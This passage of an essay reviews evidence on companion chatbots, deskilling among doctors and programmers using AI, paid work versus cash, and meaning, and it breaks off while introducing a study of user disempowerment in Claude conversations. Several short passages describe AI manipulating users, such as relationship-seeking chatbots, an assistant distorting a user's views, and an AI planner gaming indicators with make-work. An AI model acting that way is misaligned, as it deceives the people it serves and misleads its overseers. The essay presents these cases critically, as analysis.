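In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) did include a group without a companion. They asked 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games, and found no significant difference between the groups in social health or relationships. However, participants who thought of the chatbot as more human reported that it had more influence on their dealings with family and friends. The null result is mildly reassuring about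 light use, but ten minutes a day leaves plenty of time for friends, and a trial of this size could easily miss a small effect.

A larger set of trials, with 3,532 people, tested the chatbot's manner directly. Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model internally to vary how strongly it encouraged a relationship with the user. People at first enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions more, but the enjoyment faded over four weeks, while their attachment to the chatbot and their wish for future AI companionship grew. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health.

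This is the most worrying of the four results for anyone who uses engagement as an indicator, because people came to want the companion more as they enjoyed it less. A company that tracked only how many users came back would conclude that the product was succeeding. Satisfaction ratings would be a better indicator, since they would at least show the fading enjoyment. But the trials did not find that users' lives got worse, and it is not unusual for people to like a product somewhat and get no measurable benefit from it.

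None of these trials lasted long enough to show much about close relationships, since most friendships can survive a month of neglect. Adults who join a trial also have friends and social skills that they acquired before AI companions existed, whereas a child who has confided in a chatbot since the age of eight might never acquire them. In Bucharest, researchers found no differences in heart and metabolic health at age 16, but the differences in weight and waist size appeared in the follow-up at 22. Nobody knows whether AI companions have similar delayed effects, but a four-week trial would not reveal them.

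Random assignment of individuals has another weakness here, because a relationship involves two people. If Ana gets an AI companion and stops ringing Ben, she may feel fine while he becomes lonelier. If Ben is not in the trial, researchers won't record his loss. If he is in the group without a companion, his loneliness will count in the companion's favour. Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning whole schools or towns and surveying everyone in them, but they would need many towns and several years, and the company would probably have replaced the chatbot before they finished.

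## Craft: coal miners, doctors and programmers

Craft includes skill, the standards workers hold themselves to, and the satisfaction they get from meeting those standards. Skill is fairly easy to test, because an employer can take a tool away and see what the worker can still do. Standards and satisfaction are harder to observe, and both can decline while output rises. The classic research on a mechanized craft, from British coal mines, is mainly about standards and satisfaction, while recent studies of doctors and programmers who use AI are about skill.

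### How the longwall divided the work

Before mechanization, British miners commonly worked in small crews that were responsible for the whole job of getting coal and managed themselves. Mechanization brought the "longwall", a long coal face that dozens of men worked in stages over three shifts. In one Durham pit, men on the first shift undercut the coal with electric machines, cleared out the cut, drilled the coal and blasted it loose. On the next shift, "fillers" shovelled it onto a conveyor belt and propped up the roof. On the third, "pullers" moved the conveyor forward while stonemen extended the tunnels. Each man had one task, and supervisors took over the coordination that crews had done themselves.

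Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that engineers designed whatever organisation the machines seemed to require. Managers presumed that better pay and conditions would make up for anything the men lost, and they expected the machines to raise productivity. But by 1949 productivity was lagging behind mechanization. Men were leaving for the factories, those who stayed missed about 20% of their shifts, and disputes were frequent even though conditions had improved.

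Trist studied the mines with Ken Bamforth, a former miner. According to *Sociotechnical Systems*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, their 1951 article *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* argued that the new technology had broken up the miners' social structure. Bamforth had also found an alternative at the Yorkshire colliery where he used to work. The men on a new seam, the Haighmoor, had gone back to self-governing groups whose members swapped tasks and shifts, though with more machinery than before. Absence and accidents were low, and output was high.

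The regional coal board stopped the research and objected to any mention of the Haighmoor in the article. It said the scheme would not work on longwalls and that publicity would raise hopes it could not meet. Trist believed the board also feared losing control to the groups. He told this story thirty years later, as the leading champion of such groups, and attributed some of the resistance to unconscious envy, so his account of the board's motives needs some caution.

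### Two coal faces compared

The Tavistock team later found longwalls in Durham where self-governing groups of 40 to 50 men ran the whole cycle, which the Yorkshire board had thought impossible. Miners called this "composite" working. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared one composite face with one conventional face in the same seam at a neighbouring pit.

The 38 men on the conventional face belonged to 14 separate groups, each paid for its own task. The men who undercut the coal were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving some coal for the fillers to dig out. The fillers were paid by the ton and gave little thought to how their roof supports would affect the pullers. A quarter of all working time went on extra jobs that one group had made for another. Nobody objected, because they were paid for the extra jobs too. Every group could do well by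 its own measure while the face ran late.

On the composite face, 41 men shared one pay packet equally and arranged their own rotation. They avoided leaving trouble for the next shift because they might be working it themselves. Trist and colleagues report a higher standard of workmanship there, with roof timbers in a straight line and no coal left lying. On the conventional face, the timber was badly set and coal had spilled along the conveyor.

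| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Shifts missed, all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts missed because of accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Shifts missed with no reason given | 4.3% | 0.4% |

The composite face produced 51% more per man, but it also had thicker coal and better haulage. Its advantage falls to about 22% when output is measured against the researchers' estimates of what each face could have produced.

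A comparison of two faces can't show how the two systems perform on average. Trist and colleagues accept that the better conventional faces probably outproduced the worse composite ones. The composite team had also chosen its own members, so reliable men may have picked each other. The different pay systems are a bigger problem, because up to 42% of a composite miner's possible earnings depended on the output of the whole face. That might have made men set their timber straight whether or not they took any pride in it.

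A second comparison avoids the pay problem. Two neighbouring composite faces had the same pay agreement, machines and seam, but the men on one mostly kept to a single task while those on the other moved between tasks. The face with more rotation extracted only 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. Absence differed more clearly. When the work became much heavier in the last five months, single days off doubled on the face with fixed tasks and hardly changed on the other. Varied work therefore seems to have helped the men cope, but shared pay may explain much of the larger output gap in the first comparison.

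Before the researchers presented their results, the manager had recommended the seam as a "very normal and well established" operation. Trist and colleagues write that people at the pit had over the years come to accept the conventional face's level of performance as natural. Output figures were available every day, but a low figure looks normal if most other faces have the same problem.

The coal board received the findings in 1958 and did not dispute them. It was busy closing uneconomic pits and negotiating a national pay agreement, and it did not want to disturb the union. As at Stafford Hospital, people with authority knew about the loss and gave it little weight.

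In these pits craft and output apparently went together, so a planner interested only in tonnage would have had reason to protect the craft. A very capable AI planner might have found composite working long before Bamforth did. But this protection lasts only while getting coal depends on miners' judgement. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, argue that miners' groups kept much of their autonomy through new machinery and changes in pay, but lost it to full automation, which came with surveillance systems that let managers see how the men worked. Craft in the mines was largely a by-product good, and it disappeared when the production method no longer needed it.

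### Doctors with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. It is an unusually good indicator of skill, because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

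*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether doctors who use AI in colonoscopies get worse at doing them without it. "Deskilling" here means losing an ability through relying on a tool. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 in a trial that switched it on or off by date. The researchers used past records from 19 experienced doctors to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

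| | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. If a hospital had started keeping records only after it bought the system, it would have compared 25.3% with AI to 22.4% without it and concluded that AI was helping. Doctors using AI found slightly less than doctors had before it was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some published trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it may have been relying on it on other days.

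The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes that winter may have contributed to the decline in detection. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many of the examinations in the study as before. The later patients were a little younger, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

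Much of the fall came from a few people. The five women doctors' rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. The centres that started highest generally fell furthest. Some of this could be regression to the mean, in which people return to their normal level after an unusually good spell. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the doctors may mainly have missed the less dangerous growths.

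Marcin Romańczyk, who led the research, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance. In a later exchange of letters, he and his co-authors called the work hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

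| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers detected no change in either group's performance from before the doctors had AI to after it was removed. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change in that group.

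In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and also saw no decline in their performance when they examined patients without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The study took place at one centre, and the team included developers of the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some harm from AI.

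The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so they don't come from rival groups. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors who expect to have AI again soon may look less carefully without it, then recover the habit once they know it is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had lost attention more than skill. That would still be bad for the patients they saw on days without AI, but a hospital could reverse it.

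### Programmers learning a new library

The Polish doctors had qualified 28 years earlier on average, long before AI could help them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial for Anthropic on people who had AI while they were still learning. In it, 52 mostly junior software engineers had to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. The researchers let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. Everyone completed two coding tasks and then took a 14-question quiz on understanding, reading and debugging code.

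The group with AI finished in about 23 minutes and the group that coded by hand in about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The largest gap was on debugging, or finding out why code fails.

Results varied a lot with how people used the assistant. According to InfoQ (2026), those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, about the same as people without AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. This shows that a person can use AI and still learn. But participants chose their own approach, and the keenest learners may have chosen to ask questions, so telling the others to do the same might not have helped them learn more.

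The trial was small, covered one library and tested people right after the tasks, so it can't show what they would have known after six months on the job. Coding assistants have also improved a lot, and a newer one would probably save more time and make delegation more tempting. Still, random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the Polish study, and Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, had no commercial reason to want this result.

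Later work mostly supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the AI was no longer available. This may be partly because people who find the puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help.

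Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, used records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests that enforces no limit on AI. Some programmers use AI in place of practice and others use it to practise better, and both can submit equally good work. Yao linked the records to two international competitions that ban AI and watch entrants in person. The patterns suggest that people who had learned with AI got through the qualifying rounds, while those who had let it do the work did not. So AI can also help people build skill, but the work they produce with it doesn't show whether it has.

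### Why the loss stays hidden

Suppose doctors at a clinic find adenomas in 28% of patients by themselves and in 30% with AI. Over ten years their unaided rate falls to 20%, while their rate with AI stays at 30%. The AI is down one day in a hundred. The clinic's overall rate is then 29.90%, compared with 29.98% if the doctors had kept their skill. No manager would notice a difference of 0.08 points, but on days without AI the doctors would find adenomas in 8 fewer patients out of every hundred than before.

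A tool that often fails gives people practice and exposes lost skill, so the better the tool, the longer people can lose skill without noticing. They find out when the tool fails badly or meets a case it can't handle.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that neither company usage records nor experiments can currently settle whether AI is eroding skills across society. Companies now have huge records of how people use AI, but these don't show whether anyone is forming new skills. Experiments can measure skill formation, but only in small groups.

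Losing a skill through disuse is also different from never acquiring it. A doctor who has become careless can probably recover with practice, as the Norwegian results suggest. A junior programmer who has always delegated debugging has no earlier skill to recover. An employer may not see this problem for decades, because its senior staff learned the work before AI and can step in when something breaks. When they retire, the employer loses the people who could have taught the skill. The men on the Haighmoor seam could revive the old way of working partly because miners still remembered it in 1949.

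A hospital can find out sooner than that. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend recording performance with and without AI as separate indicators and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. Of the protections for the six goods, this is probably the easiest to put in place, and reviewers could require it before approving a plan. If the AI helps, patients will get worse care on the days without it, though doctors could do some of the practice on simulators.

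### Standards that output figures leave out

A test without the tool works for skills that someone has already identified and can score. Colonoscopy is a lucky case because researchers have linked a simple count to later cancers, but most crafts have no such measure. Much of skill is also handling unusual situations, which a test of common ones will mostly miss. When conditions got rough on the Durham face with more rotation, the team put its most experienced men on the crucial jobs. A test of how fast each man could shovel would not have measured the judgement behind that decision.

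Standards are harder still to measure, because usually only other practitioners can tell whether someone has met them, and even practitioners don't always agree. The software maintainers who turned down AI-written changes that had passed automated tests were applying such standards, but they also turned down some human-written changes that their projects had merged. A reviewer outside the trade could not easily tell which of those judgements reflected good craft and which reflected taste.

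A mine inspector could have checked whether the timber stood in a straight line. But on the composite face, straight timber was a sign that the men cared how they left the place for the next shift. If managers had started paying for straight timber, they would have got it, but they would also have created a fifteenth group of men negotiating its own price list.

Satisfaction is no easier to measure. Trist and colleagues used absence as a sign of strain, which is reasonable, but men also stay away because they are injured or can afford a day off. Asking workers directly is better. In the late 1930s, for example, Trist interviewed jute spinners in Dundee after their employers had reorganised the work and made it less skilled, and some said they might as well be unemployed. Those spinners remembered the old job, but recruits who have only done one small task may report that they are fairly content.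 Satisfaction scores would then recover as the older workers left.

### Are abandoned skills a loss?

People have given up many skills without much regret, such as doing long division by hand and digging coal with a pick. Van de Sande and colleagues take this view of the Polish doctors, comparing AI to calculators and autopilots. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can give more attention to other parts, such as inspecting more of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is absent or wrong.

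New crafts also appear. In the chemical plants and power stations that the Tavistock team studied around 1960, workers no longer handled the material. They monitored and adjusted a complex process, which took more perception and understanding than manual skill. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible for them. About 45% described doing familiar work faster, 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, such as building and directing AI agents.

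The survey is decent evidence that some programmers have gained something, so counting only the losses to craft would be unfair to them. But Choudhuri asked what AI had unlocked, which invites positive answers, and only about one developer in eight described a new kind of work. The answers also can't show how long directing agents will need human skill. The composite miners developed a new craft around the machines of the 1950s, but later machines ended it.

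The comparison with calculators works best where people can trust the tool without having the skill it replaced. A shopkeeper doesn't need long division to rely on a calculator. Programming is different for now, because someone has to notice when the AI's code is wrong, and Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging. DevClass (2026) quotes the concern behind the research, that supervising more capable AI becomes harder "if humans have weaker capabilities". Planning a city is also a craft. If planners learn it by approving AI plans based on indicators, each generation will be less able to recognise a bad plan with good indicators.

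## Meaning: paid work and cash in a refugee camp

A job that takes almost no skill can still matter a great deal to the person doing it. In the winter of 2019–20, economists paid refugees in Bangladesh to walk round their part of the camp and record their neighbours' activities with tick marks. They gave other refugees the same money for answering a few questions once a week. Anyone comparing the two plans by income would have rated them equal, but the workers' mental health improved about four times as much as the other group's.

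### Tick marks for 150 taka a day

About 780,000 Rohingya fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar in late 2017 and settled at the southern tip of Bangladesh, where the law bars them from formal jobs. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 745 of them, aged 18 to 45, none of whom had worked in the previous two weeks. The participants spent about eight waking hours a day on leisure, much of it napping or sitting idle, and 78% screened positive for depression. Refugees in the camps regularly asked for *haather kaaj*, something to keep the hands busy.

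The researchers divided the participants at random by camp block, with five people in each block:

| Group | People | Average weekly pay | What they did for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 415 | 450 taka | Three days of surveying and a five-minute interview |
| Cash | 165 | 450 taka | A five-minute interview |
| Control | 165 | 50 taka | A five-minute interview |

The larger sum, about $5.30, was enough to at least double what a refugee could consume in a week. To earn it, workers went round their block four times a day and marked on a picture sheet what fifteen neighbours were doing, such as eating or sitting at a tea stall. This took about two and a half hours a day. Staff checked the sheets for mistakes and copying, and told the workers that aid organisations needed better data on how refugees spent their time.

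The researchers combined seven measures, including depression, stress, self-worth and life satisfaction, into one index. After eight weeks, work had raised the index by 0.21 units compared with the control group, and cash had raised it by 0.06, which could easily be chance. Depression severity fell by 0.24 standard deviations among the workers. For comparison, refugees who had lost someone close to them in the violence were 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than the others at the start.

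People sometimes tell an employer what they think the employer wants to hear, but the workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which are hard to fake. Some of the benefits remained six weeks after the job ended.

The researchers then offered the workers one more week at various wages. About 70% would do it for nothing (66% in the paper's abstract). Of all the workers, 55% chose the unpaid week over 200 taka, about as much as the average refugee had in savings, for answering a short survey. Nearly everyone who wanted the extra week completed it. But giving up money for one week after two months of wages is easier than doing so for a year, and some workers may have hoped to stay on good terms with an employer. Hussam and colleagues tested for that hope by giving half the participants a certificate to show other employers, and it made no difference to their well-being.

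### What the income figures would show

Since both groups received 450 taka a week, a plan scored on income treats the work and the cash as equal. A more sophisticated score could do worse. Economists usually model work as a cost to the worker, so they might subtract something for the 7.5 hours a week that the job took. Suppose they value an hour of free time at 20 taka:

| How reviewers value one week | Work | Cash |
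|---|---|---|
| Income only | 450 | 450 |
| Income minus the value of lost free time | 300 | 450 |
| Income plus the 200 taka that most workers gave up to keep working | at least 650 | 450 |

The last row applies to the 55% who turned down the money, and they had already taken the effort of the work into account when they chose. A reviewer who subtracted the lost free time would have counted the work as a loss for most of the workers, when it was a benefit. Cash would also look cheaper to deliver, because nobody has to check the tick marks.

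Adding more of the usual indicators would not have helped much. The two groups spent, saved and borrowed in similar ways. Life satisfaction, the most obvious proxy for everything income leaves out, rose significantly in both. The groups did differ on the depression questionnaire, so reviewers who included it would have had good reason to prefer the paid work. But a low depression score doesn't show that people have something worthwhile to do, and a planner could presumably lower depression in other ways.

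None of the seven measures directly measured meaning. For the closest one, participants thought of the person who brings the most value to their family, gave that person a 10 and then ranked themselves. Men ranked themselves higher after working and lower after receiving cash. Women ranked themselves higher after either. Men in this community traditionally support their families, so cash they hadn't worked for may have reminded them that they couldn't, even though the researchers had presented it as payment for the interviews.

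Hussam and colleagues looked for other explanations and found little support for them. Apart from the job, workers spent their time much as the cash group did, and people who had been the most idle beforehand did not gain more. A calendar of working days had no effect on those who received one. Workers felt worse the longer it had been since their last shift, which suggests that the work itself helped, not just having a job. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers did not randomly vary most of the job's features.

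### A village with unlimited free time

The best-known study of people without work comes from Marienthal, a textile village near Vienna whose only factory closed in 1929. *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes the village about two years later, when three-quarters of the families depended on unemployment payments. Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had acquired more books and stopped charging to borrow them. The researchers had reason to think that people might read more and get more involved in politics, since Austrian workers had fought for decades to win leisure.

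Organized activity also declined. The Social Democratic Party lost a third of its members in the village between 1927 and 1931, and the athletic club lost half. Fees for the unemployed were nominal, so cost was probably not the main reason. Most of the groups that kept their members or grew offered a financial benefit, such as the cycling club with its insurance and the cremation society. The manager of the theatre club said he now had to force people to act. Nobody looked after the park that the villagers had once been proud of, though nearly everyone had time to, and weeds covered its paths.

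The researchers asked people to record what they did each hour. One man woke his sons for school, fetched wood and water, and went out to avoid discussing lunch with his wife. For the rest of the morning he wrote, "In the meantime midday comes around". Of 100 men, 88 no longer wore a watch. The researchers hid at a window and counted how often people stopped while walking down the main street. Well over half of the men stopped at least three times, compared with 3 of the 32 women.

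Several indicators held steady or improved. Free time had grown. The adults' health improved at first, because they no longer breathed the factory's dust. Election turnout stayed above 90%, though voting was compulsory. The fist fights that used to follow party meetings had largely stopped, which the researchers thought was probably because everyone, whatever their party, was now in the same position.

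No reviewer would have approved the closure of the factory, because family incomes fell to about a quarter of normal wages. The drop in income also makes it hard to say how much harm came from the loss of work itself. Families who held up well had about 34 schillings a month per adult equivalent, while those in despair or apathy had 19 to 25. Hunger and worry could explain much of the decline in reading. The Rohingya experiment gives better evidence about the effect of work because it held money constant.

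Clavey (2019), in *Resiliency or Resignation*, argues that admirers of the Marienthal study have largely overlooked its political origins in Vienna's socialist movement. Those origins do not obviously count against the findings, because many socialists expected mass unemployment to make workers rebel, and the researchers reported resignation instead.

In 2020 Austria's employment service offered a job to everyone in the same town who had been out of work for nine months or more. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, randomly assigned the first 62 participants to start either at once or four months later. Those who started first had more structure in their day, more social contact and a stronger sense of collective purpose than those still waiting. Comparisons with similar people in other towns suggest that most of the benefit lasted for years. Participants'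 incomes rose too, so this experiment can't separate the effects of work from those of money either. It does show that people who lose a sense of purpose through unemployment can regain it when they are given a suitable job.

### Rich countries with less meaning

Reviewers could leave meaning out with little risk if it generally rose with income or life satisfaction. Among individuals, meaning and life satisfaction are only loosely correlated. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a review that pools 136 results, finds an average correlation of 0.36, so each accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other.

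Oishi and Diener (2014), in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life*, compared 132 countries and found that people in rich countries were much more satisfied with life, but people in poor ones more often felt that life had meaning. Religion accounted for part of the difference in meaning, even after they adjusted for education, birth rates and individualism. In a press release, *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*, the Association for Psychological Science went further and said that people lose a sense of meaning as their countries become richer. That may be true, but a comparison between countries doesn't show how meaning changes within a country as it becomes richer.

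The Global Flourishing Study, which has surveyed more than 200,000 people, found a similar pattern. It asked people how far they agreed, from 0 to 10, with the statement "I understand my purpose in life". The averages below come from *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1*, and the incomes from Lomas, Koga and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*:

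| Country | Purpose score | Income per person, adjusted for prices |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.87 | $15,600 |
| Kenya | 8.51 | $6,300 |
| Mexico | 8.44 | $25,600 |
| Israel | 8.44 | $53,400 |
| United States | 6.99 | $81,700 |
| Sweden | 6.65 | $70,200 |
| Japan | 5.67 | $50,200 |

Ranking all 22 countries on income and purpose gives a correlation of about −0.75, where −1 would mean that purpose fell with every step up in income. Israel is a clear exception. VanderWeele (2025), in *Insights From the Global Flourishing Study*, notes that Israel has fairly high attendance at religious services for a rich country. He suggests that the West may have given up too much in pursuit of economic gain, though he advises treating the answers with caution.

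The result for satisfaction depends on how the question is asked. The best-known version asks people to imagine a ladder with the best possible life at the top and the worst at the bottom, and to say which step they are on. Lomas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between a country's income and its people's answers to the ladder question. When the survey asked people directly how satisfied they were with life, the correlation was 0.05. The image of a ladder seems to make people think of money and status. Reviewers could therefore reasonably say they had gone beyond income and still disagree. Those who used the ladder would tend to prefer the rich countries, those who asked about satisfaction would see little difference, and those who asked about purpose would prefer the poor ones.

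### Why a meaning score is hard to interpret

People give fairly consistent answers to questionnaires about meaning, so the main difficulty is knowing what the answers refer to. Catapano, Quoidbach and colleagues (2022) define meaning as the experience of one's life as having value, purpose and coherence. A person can have one of these without the others. A retired bus driver may think his life makes perfect sense and that nobody would notice if he stayed in bed. Someone caring for a sick parent may be certain that it matters but have no idea where her life is going. On the statement "I understand my purpose in life", the bus driver would score higher if he took it to be about coherence, and the carer would score higher if she took it to be about duty.

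These differences are worse across languages and religions. A devout person may agree strongly because they believe God has a purpose for everyone, regardless of what they themselves did this week. Someone else may think the statement is about career plans. *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1* advises caution in comparing countries, because translations, answering habits and interview seasons differed. The survey also relied on a single question, which could not cover every side of the idea.

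Adaptation is a problem even within one village. Jahoda and colleagues describe a father in Marienthal who had led a band and gone to concerts in Vienna. By the time they met him, he led the band only now and then, because people couldn't afford to pay for music. He had given up the concerts, his newspaper and his hopes of educating his children, and he told them, "One can get along like this as well". He didn't seem especially dissatisfied. This kind of resignation was the most common attitude in the village. A survey that began after the factory closed might have recorded it as contentment.

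Hardship can also raise the meaning score. Live Science's *What does it take for people to flourish?* reports that early hardship seemed to build purpose in some countries, including the United States and Argentina. On average, though, people who had a hard childhood report less purpose as adults, according to *Identifying childhood correlates of adult purpose and meaning across 22 countries*. Catapano and colleagues argue that people with less money have to rely more on meaning to feel happy because they can't afford many other sources of happiness. A flood that brings a whole town out to fill sandbags might well raise the town's meaning score for a month, but people would still reject a plan that caused a flood.

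Reported meaning is harder to use as an indicator than loneliness or hospital deaths, where reviewers can assume that less is better. They need to know where the meaning comes from before they can assume that more is better. An AI planner told to maximize it might do better by withholding comforts or encouraging people to believe in a national struggle than by improving anyone's life. The crude minimums that protected other goods are still useful here because a sharp fall in the score would be a reason to investigate, though a high score is a poor reason to stop investigating.

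### Does anyone have to need you?

People who fear that automation will take meaning out of life often argue that meaning depends on being needed. The women of Marienthal are probably the best evidence for this. They had lost the same jobs as the men and were just as poor, but they still had children to feed and clothes to mend, which poverty made harder. Jahoda and colleagues call them "merely unpaid, not really unemployed" and saw no sign that they had lost their sense of time. But being needed at home was evidently not enough for them. Many wanted to go back to the factory, and one said it was "not only for the money", because alone between four walls "one isn't really alive".

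The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme case in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*. He imagines a "solved world" in which machines do everything useful better than people can. Jobs disappear, and so does the practical reason for much of what people do in their free time. Going to the gym, for example, has little point if a pill makes people just as fit. Bostrom thinks a good deal could remain even then, including pleasure, rich experiences, activities that people enjoy for their own sake and goals that they set themselves. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club herself, and no machine can do that for her. Other people can also supply a purpose, as when a daughter wants her father to play at her wedding even though a better pianist is available.

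Bostrom describes these possibilities in detail but does less to show that people would find them sufficient. The evidence on goals that people set themselves is discouraging. The men of Marienthal could have restored their park and run their theatre. Hussam and colleagues point out that the refugees in the camp could have organized something like the surveying themselves, but hadn't. Both groups were poor and demoralized, and the refugees had survived a massacre, so neither is a fair test of what rested and wealthy people would do.

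The experiment gives Bostrom more support on a different point. The surveying job was hardly necessary, since the researchers had designed it for the study, and they found little sign that its usefulness to the community explained the benefit. The workers seem to have benefited because somebody wanted the work done and checked it, and because they felt they had a higher standing at home. People may need somebody to expect something of them, even if the task isn't essential.

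That would make meaning easier both to provide and to fake. An AI planner could employ a whole city to count things that sensors already count. Reviewers would see full employment, and a survey of meaning might look good too, as long as the residents believed that someone used their figures. Whether they would be missing anything depends on whether meaning requires actually mattering or only feeling that one matters, which no survey can settle. There is also a practical risk that the residents would find out their counts weren't needed. In the camp, no machine was doing the count better, so the experiment doesn't show how workers would feel if one were.

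### From the camp to a rich automated society

The effect probably won't be the same size outside the camp. The refugees could not legally take a job or travel freely, most were depressed, and they had few ways to fill a day. The job was also pleasant, as Hussam and colleagues acknowledge, with short hours and a kind employer. A wealthy person with friends, a garden and a choir would have less to gain from a job making tick marks. The result still shows that two plans can give people equal incomes and leave them in quite different states of mind, so reviewers can't assume that replacing everyone's wages would also replace the other things they got from working.

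Retirement is a closer comparison, since many retired people have enough money and no job. In the Global Flourishing Study, retired people score 7.80 on purpose, compared with 7.67 for employees and 7.08 for unemployed people looking for work. Older people report more purpose anyway, and 7.80 is almost exactly the average for people in their sixties and seventies, so there is no sign that retirement itself adds or removes much. Lomas and colleagues similarly think that the harm to life satisfaction and happiness comes from needing a job and failing to find one, and that people who are secure and don't want a job are mostly fine.

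This is the most hopeful evidence for a society without work, but retired people can look back on decades of employment, and other people think they have earned their rest. Someone who is 25 and will never have a job has neither advantage. Money alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, because the unemployed trail everyone else in life satisfaction and happiness by especially wide margins in rich countries such as Sweden, Australia and Japan.

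The shame might disappear if nobody had a job. The Rohingya men who felt diminished by cash were comparing themselves with an idea of what a man provides, and that idea might not survive a generation of automation. But Marienthal suggests the change would be slow. Almost every family there was in the same position, and the men were still at a loss after two years. However, they were hungry and had at first expected the factory to reopen, so they had little reason to build a different kind of life.

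This would be hard to settle with a trial. Suppose a city gave everyone in one district a full income and automated their jobs for five years. The adults might suffer more than later generations would, because they grew up expecting to work, or less, because they would still have skills, friends from work and memories of being useful. Researchers would do better to ask the district's children about twenty years later.

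## Autonomy: handing judgement and decisions to AI

When people stop using their own judgement and rely on AI, their survey answers may no longer be their own. If someone asks an AI assistant what to think of a plan and repeats the answer to a pollster, the poll records the assistant's opinion. This makes autonomy harder to survey than dignity or meaning, where answers can be hard to interpret but are still the respondents' own.

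### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that people were losing their own judgement. Sharma and McCain did the research at Anthropic, which develops Claude. The paper counts people as "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife when she doesn't really see it that way. It might also write a comment to the planners that she sends without noticing that it misstates her position.

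Claude did the reading, which protected users' privacy. A small model filtered out conversations where the problem hardly arises, such as requests for help with code. A larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for beliefs, value judgements and actions. Asking "should I send this now?" is mild, for instance, while handing over many decisions in different parts of life is severe. A transcript rarely shows what a person values or does afterwards, so the ratings mostly measure "disempowerment potential", meaning that the conversation could lead to a distortion. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

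| What Claude might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
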